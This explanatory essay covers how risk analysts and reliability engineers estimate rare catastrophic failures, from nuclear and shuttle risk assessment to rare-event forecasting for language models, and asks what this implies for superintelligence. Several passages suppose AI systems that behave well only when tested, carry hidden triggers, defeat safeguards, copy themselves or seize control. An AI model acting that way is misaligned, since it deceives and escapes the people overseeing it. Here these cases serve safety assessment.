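The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, WASH-1400, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with melted fuel, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate and only just within the study's margin of error of a factor of five either way.

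The ratio depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents, to the end of 2012 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Five melted reactor cores, to the end of 2012 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 times |
| Two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Three accidents, to the end of 2024 | about 1 in 6,700 | 3 times |

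The second row differs from the first because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues treated them as one accident because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three, which is right for estimating how often accidents start. But WASH-1400's figure was a rate per reactor, and an estimate of how many cores will melt should count five meltdowns. The last row assumes that about 400 reactors kept running without another meltdown, bringing the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years by the end of 2024.

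Benjamin and colleagues considered both the whole record and the early years, and concluded that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction. The upper end is questionable, because a period that ends soon after Chernobyl is bound to show a high accident rate. There were also only three accidents, and the chance of three or more by 2012 would have been 4% even if WASH-1400 had been exactly right. WASH-1400 covered American reactors and had not examined Chernobyl's Soviet design.

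The causes of the accidents are better evidence than their number that risk analyses left things out. At Three Mile Island, the control-room instruments did not show the operators what was wrong, and WASH-1400 had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl, the operators took dangerous actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues considered only Fukushima a known risk, and acknowledged that some people would call that risk underappreciated. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, which is close to the prediction, so WASH-1400 may have been fairly accurate about the accidents it included.

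### Adding a margin for what is missing

Engineers routinely add a margin to their estimates of a spacecraft's weight or cost, but NASA's policies did not require one for the probability of losing the crew. Benjamin and colleagues proposed a margin based on past programmes:

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

The margin ratio is the omitted risk divided by the known risk. If it is 4, an analyst who has calculated a risk of 1 in 1,000 should report 5 in 1,000.

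They derived the shuttle's ratio by comparing the end-of-programme PRA model with a version altered to reflect what analysts might have believed if neither accident had happened. The altered version gave booster failures and debris strikes the low probabilities they had after NASA's repairs. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full model's risk estimate was about five times the altered model's, so the margin ratio was about 4. By the 87th flight, the full model's estimate was about three times as high.

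For older rockets, the ratio of total risk to known risk had to be inferred from the fall in the failure rate. The paper attributes part of the fall to better control of known risks and the rest to the discovery of omitted ones. On this basis, total risk was about 10 times the known risk for early launches of the Soviet Soyuz family, 3 times for Atlas, and no higher than the known risk for Delta. The paper cautions that other methods applied to the same launches gave quite different early failure rates.

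Their guidelines tie each ratio to the conditions in which people develop a system. The last column shows the result of applying each ratio to a calculated risk of 1 in a million.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main basis | 1 in a million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with a risk that has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights | 1 in 1,000,000 |
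| about 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology or scaling beyond experience | Delta | 1 in 500,000 |
| about 2 | New technology or scaling beyond experience, with either moderate time pressure or a firm priority on safety | Atlas, and the shuttle if it had had its later improvements | 1 in 333,000 |
| about 4 | As above, with significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, and hierarchical management | Shuttle | 1 in 200,000 |
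| up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, scaling well beyond experience | Soyuz | 1 in 100,000 |

Each ratio above zero is based mainly on one or two rockets, although data on aircraft parts, army equipment and human error gave ratios in the same general range. The conditions also overlap, so nobody can tell how much of the Soyuz figure is due to haste and how much to new technology. The table summarizes a few histories and is meant to indicate typical sizes.

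They multiplied the known risk instead of adding a fixed amount because they thought that efforts to reduce known risks usually reduce omitted ones too. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began to photograph the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the same inspection could find damage from tiny meteoroids. But the paper notes that a narrow repair, aimed at only one listed accident, would not reduce the omitted risks.

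*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) later replaced the single ratio with a range. It defined a completeness factor as the known risk divided by the total risk. A margin ratio of 4 corresponds to a completeness of 0.2, since the analysis has found one-fifth of the risk. Nobody knows the true completeness of an analysis, so the paper gave it a probability distribution. In the paper's example, the distribution had a mean of 0.3, which Everett and Dezfuli considered roughly right for a system like the shuttle.

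Suppose an analyst calculates a known risk of exactly 1 in a million and divides it by a completeness drawn from that distribution. The total risk averages 3.8 in a million, and 90% of the results lie between 2.1 and 6.8 in a million. The average is higher than 1 divided by 0.3 because low values of completeness raise the total more than high values reduce it.

Everett and Dezfuli's full method also uses the analyst's prior belief about the total risk. In their example, the PRA gave a failure probability of 0.1, while experts familiar with similar systems believed it was about 0.3. Combining these with the completeness factor gave 0.32. In the slides for the paper, they justify giving outside experience so much weight by arguing that a PRA "answers the wrong question", because it gives the probability of failure from known causes when the decision-maker wants the probability of failure from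 any cause.

### Whether the multiplier applies to AI

If a body deciding whether to lift a ban on superintelligence received an estimate of 1 in a million, it could multiply that by ten, the most cautious figure in the table, and work with 1 in 100,000. This would be better than using the original estimate but probably still too low, because AI does not meet the conditions under which the multiplier was derived.

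Benjamin and colleagues' table applies only if the known risk is consistent with the results for similar systems that have substantial operating experience and full-scope PRAs. They ruled out using it with analyses that knowingly omit important sources of risk. The shuttle met the first condition reasonably well, since its launch system drew on the Titan rocket and its successors, but no comparable system exists for superintelligence. Everett and Dezfuli's method also relies on a record that superintelligence lacks. They thought it reasonable to doubt that a new rocket would fail less often than 1 time in 500, because the best rockets had levelled off at about 1 in 200. They also argued that someone with no belief about the total risk would have no grounds for suspecting that anything was missing. That seems wrong, since an assessor can have good reason to think a list is incomplete without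 having any idea how much is missing.

An assessor who uses a ratio also assumes that designers reduce known and omitted risks in proportion. Suppose that an AI system has a known risk of 1 in 1,000 and an omitted risk of 4 in 1,000. Its developers train it to behave well in each known danger until the known risk falls to 1 in a million. If each fix is narrow, the omitted risk is still 4 in 1,000. An assessor using a ratio of 4 would report a total of 5 in a million, which is 800 times too low. Whether fixes for AI systems are broad or narrow therefore matters at least as much as whether the assessor chooses a ratio of 4 or 9.

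Even a small chance that the list is very incomplete raises the estimate substantially. If an assessor accepts the completeness distribution above but allows a 1% chance that the list contains only a thousandth of the risk, the average total rises from 3.8 to about 14 in a million. The space data can't show whether 1% is too high or too low, because they come from rockets, whose basic physics engineers understood. They also describe unintended accidents, whereas an AI system choosing how to defeat its safeguards might well look for a way that was not on the list.

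The tenfold multiplier could be too high in some cases. An assessor who deliberately made pessimistic assumptions at every step might already have overstated the total, as NASA seems to have done for Apollo. A ban could also improve some of the conditions in the table, since a body in no hurry could remove the time pressure and require developers to put safety ahead of cost. But a ban could not provide experience with systems more capable than any that exist. When the calculated probability is very small, multiplying it by ten is better regarded as a minimum correction than as a cautious one.

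### What a wrong total can still be good for

Defenders of PRA argue that it is mainly useful for comparing risks, which it can do even if the total is wrong. In 2009 the shuttle analysis attributed about 31% of the risk to strikes by meteoroids and orbital debris, 13% to main-engine failures and 10% to debris during ascent. Debris during ascent had been the largest risk in the previous version, before changes to the foam and inspection, repair and rescue in orbit cut it by about 70%. Managers could see which measures were worth the money, and *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how they consulted the PRA when considering upgrades and a flight to the Hubble telescope.

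A written analysis also lets other people check its assumptions. When Hamlin and colleagues reviewed their data, they found that the failure probabilities behind one scenario, a cracked turbine wheel, had no adequate support. When they used values they could defend, the scenario entered the top ten. They also stated what they had left out, including spacewalks and work on the ground before launch. Nobody could check management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 in this way, because there was no calculation to inspect.

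But omissions can distort the ranking of risks as well as the total. Everett and Dezfuli accept that PRA gives insight into relative risks, but they point out that the parts of a system with the most unidentified dangers may not be those it ranks highest. For the shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed what a good PRA could have found before the first flight. They put the chance of booster failure at about 1 in 1,500, a few per cent of the known risk. A manager who relied on that ranking would have spent the safety budget elsewhere, even though a simple count of earlier rocket failures had already shown that the boosters were one of the most dangerous parts of the vehicle.

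## How much can testing without a failure prove?

Tests without a failure can show that failures are rare, but how rare depends on the number of tests. As a rough rule, n tests without a failure support the claim that the system fails less than 3/n of the time, provided that the tests resemble real use.

Unlike PRA, testing does not require analysts to list the possible failures first, so it can expose a fault that none of them had thought of.

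### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester can then ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. By convention, an outcome is surprising if its chance is below 5%, so the limit is where:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

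p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on a system's failure probability is about 3 divided by the number of tests it has completed without a failure. After 300 such tests, the limit is about 1 in 100. The true probability could be far lower, since a system that never fails would produce the same record. A limit with 99% confidence requires 4.6 instead of 3.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
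|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 tests |
| Fails less than 1 time in a million | 3 million tests |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The requirement in the last row comes from the rules for civil airliners, which allowed less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), who cite it in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think it unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

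Testers can save time by running several copies of a system at once. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

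A developer could collect 3 billion hours of testing in about four months by running a million copies of an AI model at once. But this treats one hour on each of a million copies as equivalent to a million hours on one copy. Daniels and Tudor (2022) object in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that a program will work for two hours. An AI system that needed weeks to acquire the money or computer access for a takeover would pass any number of one-hour tests.

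### Tests that differ from real use

Daniels and Tudor, two software safety engineers, show how a long clean record can mislead. Suppose a program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020, it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 in 12,000 per hour, but it fails the next day. The hours were not independent trials, because the calendar determined when the fault would appear.

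A small change in use can also invalidate a good record. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, and the change in flight conditions contributed to the loss of the first one launched. An AI model that can recognise a test creates a worse problem, because it may behave well only when it thinks somebody is testing it.

The tester also has to notice the failures. If a checking program misses half of them at random, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Littlewood and Strigini reassessed their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and they thought that more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation and the checking could be trusted.

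### Finding and fixing faults

Developers rarely test a program without seeing a failure. They usually find faults and repair them, so the program improves during testing. Reliability-growth models extrapolate this improvement to estimate how reliable the program has become.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied such a model to a military-style command and control system. Some of their results are below, with times in seconds.

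| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated average time to next failure | Testing time divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first and last rows, testing time grew almost twelvefold while reliability improved less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

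Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate to the reliability that aircraft need, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued and the program processed ten inputs a second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Finding the last bug would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

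A repair can also introduce a new fault, which might be worse than the old one. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as new and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair. An AI developer who retrains a model after every failure should probably do the same, because retraining can change the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

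### What to believe after a clean record

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, but a body deciding whether to lift a ban would want to know how likely the system is to fail next. Bayesian methods estimate this by starting with a prior, a degree of belief held before the tests, and updating it on the results.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out the answer for an observer who starts with no idea how often a program fails. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is:

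t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving another million is about 0.1%. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 without a failure.

An observer can be more confident only by starting with stronger beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. That person must already believe in roughly those odds before testing begins, and the test adds almost nothing.

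Stronger beliefs might come from how developers built the program, or from the record of earlier programs. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short record gives limited support. If a development method has produced ten products that all met their safety target, and we know nothing else about the method, the next product has a 1-in-12 chance of missing its target, even if it is no harder to build than the old ones.

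### Several versions of the same program

Some engineers have tried to back up software the way a reactor's second diesel generator backs up the first. Separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

Butler and Finelli showed how much more reliable a system can appear when its software versions are assumed to fail independently. Suppose three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

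John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, but even when they don't, their versions of a program can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails independently on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on easy ones. Each version then fails 1 time in 1,000, and two versions fail together 1 time in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together only 1 time in a million. The rate is higher because a failure by one version is a sign that the input is hard.

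Extra versions still help. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of Knight and Leveson's data in which a vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been hundreds or thousands of times more reliable. A developer who uses several AI models to check one another should expect a similar problem, especially if the models were trained on much the same data.

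### The chance that a program is perfect

Most people who assess software have some justified beliefs about it but not enough to specify a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result for the software.

This caution can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands, or occasions on which it has to act. If the assessor starts by regarding every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only how much belief that prior places below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million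 and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the number rises to 46,861.

One belief makes a large difference, which is the probability that the program is perfect and will never fail. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of this and has no idea how bad the program would be otherwise. It then passes 10,000 demands. If x is the failure probability of an imperfect program, the chance that it survives another m demands is:

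[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^(10,000 + m)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^10,000]

A conservative assessor chooses the x that makes this as low as possible. A large x would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and with a tiny x the program would probably survive the next m demands too, so the worst value is in between. For m = 10,000, it is about 1 in 14,000. The table compares the results with those for an assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely.

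| Further demands, after 10,000 clean ones | Chance of failure, all probabilities equally likely at first | Worst-case chance of failure, 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 7.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 10% |

A system is perfect in this sense if it has no tendency to cause a catastrophe, even if it makes ordinary errors every day. An assessor could give a substantial probability to that. But the last row shows that over an unlimited period, the worst-case chance of failure stays at 10% however many tests the system passes, because it may have a fault too rare for the tests to find. An assessor who wanted to get that figure down to 1 in a million would have to start out 99.9999% sure that the system was perfect.

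A single failure also invalidates the argument, since it proves that the program is imperfect. If the assessor has no other justified beliefs, the worst-case conclusion is that the program is certain to fail. Salako and Muhammad add that the standard calculation assumes demands are independent, and that small departures from independence can greatly affect the result.

Littlewood found a practical use for probable perfection in systems with a simple backup. Suppose a complex main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that its backup is imperfect. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If the two figures are independent, the chance that both systems fail is 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. Independence is a much safer assumption here than it was for the three versions, because whether the backup is perfect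 is a fixed fact about its design that a hard input can't change.

The backup has to be simple enough that someone could believe it might be perfect, perhaps because engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification. A device that cuts the power to a data centre might qualify, but a large AI model would not. Even a perfect power switch would not stop an AI system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

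### How regulators responded

Aviation regulators decided not to estimate failure rates for software. Their guidance, DO-178C, sets out how developers should write and check software, with stricter procedures for more critical functions. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that following the procedures "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The previous version, DO-178B, explained that no available method gave results trustworthy enough to assign one.

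Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that regulators demanded a very low failure probability, found that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepted a different kind of evidence that was not good enough. Good practice makes reliable software more likely, but they knew of little data on how reliable the resulting software was.

Daniels and Tudor reply that the approach has worked. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021, and in almost 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is strong evidence, but it excludes losses caused by wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. For AI, a large part of the problem is deciding what the system should do and getting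 it to learn that.

The aviation record also became available only after the aircraft had flown. A fleet of 27,000 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 37 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, even if they all used identical software.

British nuclear regulators limited how low a failure probability anyone could assume for safety-critical software. A 1991 draft guide, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, put the limit at 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add other protection.

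The limit mattered at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system used about 100,000 lines of software to shut the reactor down in an emergency, with a much simpler hard-wired system as a backup. According to Littlewood, the original requirement for the software was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and the largest computer analysis of its kind, but some of the most complex code could not be analysed and the tests were not representative of real demands. They agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. The operators' safety case was then re-examined, and the weaker figure was found to be enough.

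In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that "the protection system of Sizewell B" was required to have a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. They presumably meant the software and the backup together, since Littlewood's figures for the software alone are at least a thousand times higher. They were discouraged that designers of a newer British reactor, the UK EPR, needed 1 in a billion even though methods of demonstrating reliability had not improved to match.

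Their reassessment otherwise upheld the 1993 paper. They rejected the common reading that it had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the evidence and on the system, which can range from a protection program with a few lines of code to an air traffic control network. They also wrote that they would now put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim. They thought it useful for a calculation to show, before deployment, when the evidence gives little confidence.

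### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

An ordinary test of an AI model records only whether the model failed. But a language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can sometimes calculate how likely it was to fail even when it did not. Each test then gives them more information than the rule of three uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in deployments much larger than their tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For each query in a test set, they calculated the probability that the model would give a specified harmful answer. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

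Their method assumes a regular pattern in the worst cases. Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−5, so the exponent has shrunk by a sixth. The method predicts that it will shrink by another sixth with each tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest chance of a harmful answer from any one query |
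|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | −4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands.

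Jones and colleagues also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the instructions that set its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had not favoured the bad choice in any test. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it would act in more open-ended situations.

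The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, and the test queries always came from the same source as the queries they were meant to predict. The method therefore accounts for the small number of tests but not for differences between tests and real use. If criminals changed their requests after the model refused them, a forecast could be far too low.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

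The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has studied even rarer events in small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random text of a certain kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

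One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the search. If the search makes such inputs 10,000 times more common, the tester counts each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The other approach examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Wu and Hilton split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produced the rare output.

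Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton were more interested in the approach that uses activations, because a search for failures is useless if it can't find one. They compared the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly find one that gives a chosen output. Anyone can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the scrambling as random. A search might fail in the same way on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

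*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026), a follow-up using the same small models, confirmed that this difficulty arises in practice. The search methods often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu proposed a new method that reaches a rare event in stages, much as six successive 1-in-10 steps make up a 1-in-a-million event. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. They suggested that someone assessing a catastrophic risk might prefer the activation method, because overestimating is the safer mistake.

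Other researchers have studied larger models and complete answers. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested versions of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, after safety training had made their failures rare. They used the changes from that training to make failures common again, measured the failure rate, and extrapolated back to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The rule of three would require 300,000 answers without a failure to support a limit that low. However, the method may miss failures that have little to do with what safety training changed.

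Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead left the model unchanged. They monitored its internal activity as it wrote and gave more computation to partial answers that seemed to be heading for a failure. Any method that concentrates on likely failures can concentrate on the wrong ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if importance sampling neglects a type of failure that the original model produces, the estimate can become wildly unstable or collapse.

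Even the rarest of these events would be common in a large deployment. Jones and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a failure that occurs in 1 in a billion queries would happen about once a day. If a single answer could cause a catastrophe, keeping the yearly risk below 1 in a million would require a failure probability below about 1 in 365 quadrillion per query. A loss of control would more likely involve a long series of actions, which Wu and Hilton's experiments on single tokens did not try to cover.

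Researchers would also struggle to check an estimate that low. Wu and Hilton knew how accurate their methods were only because they could run a small model billions of times and count how often the event occurred. Experiments can show that a method works for moderately rare failures, but not that it still works for failures too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to reliability models in 1993.

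## Can the record of weaker AI systems replace the missing history?

The record of weaker AI systems can replace only part of the missing history. It shows how current models fail and whether developers can correct them, which helps in judging a new model that closely resembles the last one. It is not yet enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how often past models had a real opportunity to cause serious harm, or how close any incident came to disaster. A system able to take control might also behave differently from all the systems that could not.

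Engineers often count a predecessor's record in a new design's favour. The Delta rocket, for example, benefited from the failures of its predecessor, Thor. Nuclear regulators can quantify such a record by estimating how close each incident came to a meltdown. Researchers who study self-driving vehicles can calculate how much further operation a period of safe operation can justify.

### Scoring near misses

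Reactor cores rarely melt, but pumps fail and power lines go down every year. Engineers call such an event an accident sequence precursor if it could have led to core damage had other things gone wrong too. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the regulator analyse these events, and it set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident.

The analyst takes the plant's PRA, changes it to match what happened, and recalculates the chance of core damage. If the reactor in the earlier example loses outside power while one of its two diesel generators is under repair, the analyst treats both events as certain. The core then suffers damage if the other generator fails (2%) and nobody restores power in time (10%), so the event scores 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the same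 score to a real event in 1996, when the Catawba plant lost outside power with one generator unavailable.

An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. The significant ones include:

| Event | Chance of core damage, given what had already failed |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: fire disables safety systems | 40% |
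| Rancho Seco, 1978: faulty instruments mislead operators about cooling water | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damage to the reactor vessel's head, and other faults | 0.6% |
| Catawba, 1996: loss of outside power with a generator unavailable | 0.2% |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: relief valve sticks open | 0.1% |

Ten events that score 10% each should produce about one meltdown, so a simple way to estimate the accident rate is to add up the scores and divide by the years of operation. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and record one event that scores 10% and fifty that each score 1 in 10,000. The scores add up to 0.105, which over 1,000 reactor-years gives a rate of about 1 in 9,500 per reactor-year. One event accounts for 95% of that rate, so counting incidents would be a poor guide to the risk. The real record is similarly lopsided, with two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 making up about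 65% of the total risk, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts first applied the method to about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. They found 169 precursors and estimated one severe core-damage accident per 435 reactor-years, 46 times the core-melt rate in WASH-1400. For 1980 and 1981, after Three Mile Island led to many safety changes, the estimate fell to one per 6,250 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had recorded about one per 5,000 reactor-years. The match between the last two rates may be partly luck, but it suggests that analysts can estimate an accident rate from near misses long before there are enough accidents to measure it.

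The method relies on nearly complete reporting. American law requires operators to report these events, inspectors work permanently at every plant, and penalties are severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts also need a sound probabilistic risk assessment model, because the scores leave out any accident path the model omits. In 1990 they scored 28 precursors but could not analyse 53 other events that might have mattered. The programme also excludes security-related reports, so its scores cover random failure but not strategic failure.

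### Building confidence from safe operation

A developer can also deploy a new system on a small scale and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how fast the developer can safely expand. They used conservative Bayesian inference, starting from an assessor's prior probability that the system is perfect.

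If that prior is 90%, the assessor can be about 94% sure that the system will get through five times as much operation as it has already completed without a mishap. Smaller steps require less prior confidence:

| Further operation, compared with operation so far | Prior needed to be 95% sure of no mishap | Prior needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 82% | 96% |
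| 5 times as much | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 95% | 99% |

These amounts are totals for the whole fleet, so a growing fleet reaches them sooner. With a fixed number of vehicles, one safe year supports five more years. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one safe year supports only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1).

AI developers can expand much faster than carmakers. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model for a year without a mishap. On the same assumptions, that record supports 5,000 more copy-years. If the developer then releases a million copies, together they will reach that total in less than two days.

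The method is also much less useful when the acceptable risk is tiny, because the assessor would have to begin almost certain that the system was perfect. A cautious start doesn't prevent the first mishap, but it limits how many vehicles are on the road when one happens, and the company can then recall them. Recall would be impossible if the first mishap were a permanent loss of control over AI.

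Bishop and colleagues limit their calculation to cases where the record contains no mishaps, neither the system nor the way people use it changes, and past operation is a fair sample of future conditions. Safe driving in summer, for example, is little evidence of safety on ice. They considered the method suitable for the whole life of a simple vehicle in a controlled place such as a mine, but only for the early life of a car for public roads.

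### Counting an earlier version's record

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a strict assessor would have to start again each time. Bishop and colleagues would let the assessor count the old version's safe operation toward the new version's record if developers can convincingly show that the change did not make the system less safe. But they warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may not reduce its failure rate, which could go up and down instead.

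Even then, old evidence may be worth much less than new. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves from one setting to another. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting could replace only about 120 in the new one. When the assessor already had 200 failure-free scenarios from the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84% to 90%, and further old evidence added little.

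That example involved a move to an easier setting, where adverse conditions occurred in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. A superintelligence would be a move to a harder one, since it would have more power than its predecessors and more ways to do harm. The old evidence is valuable because of the assumption that the change is for the better, which an assessor could not make here.

### The incidents of 2026

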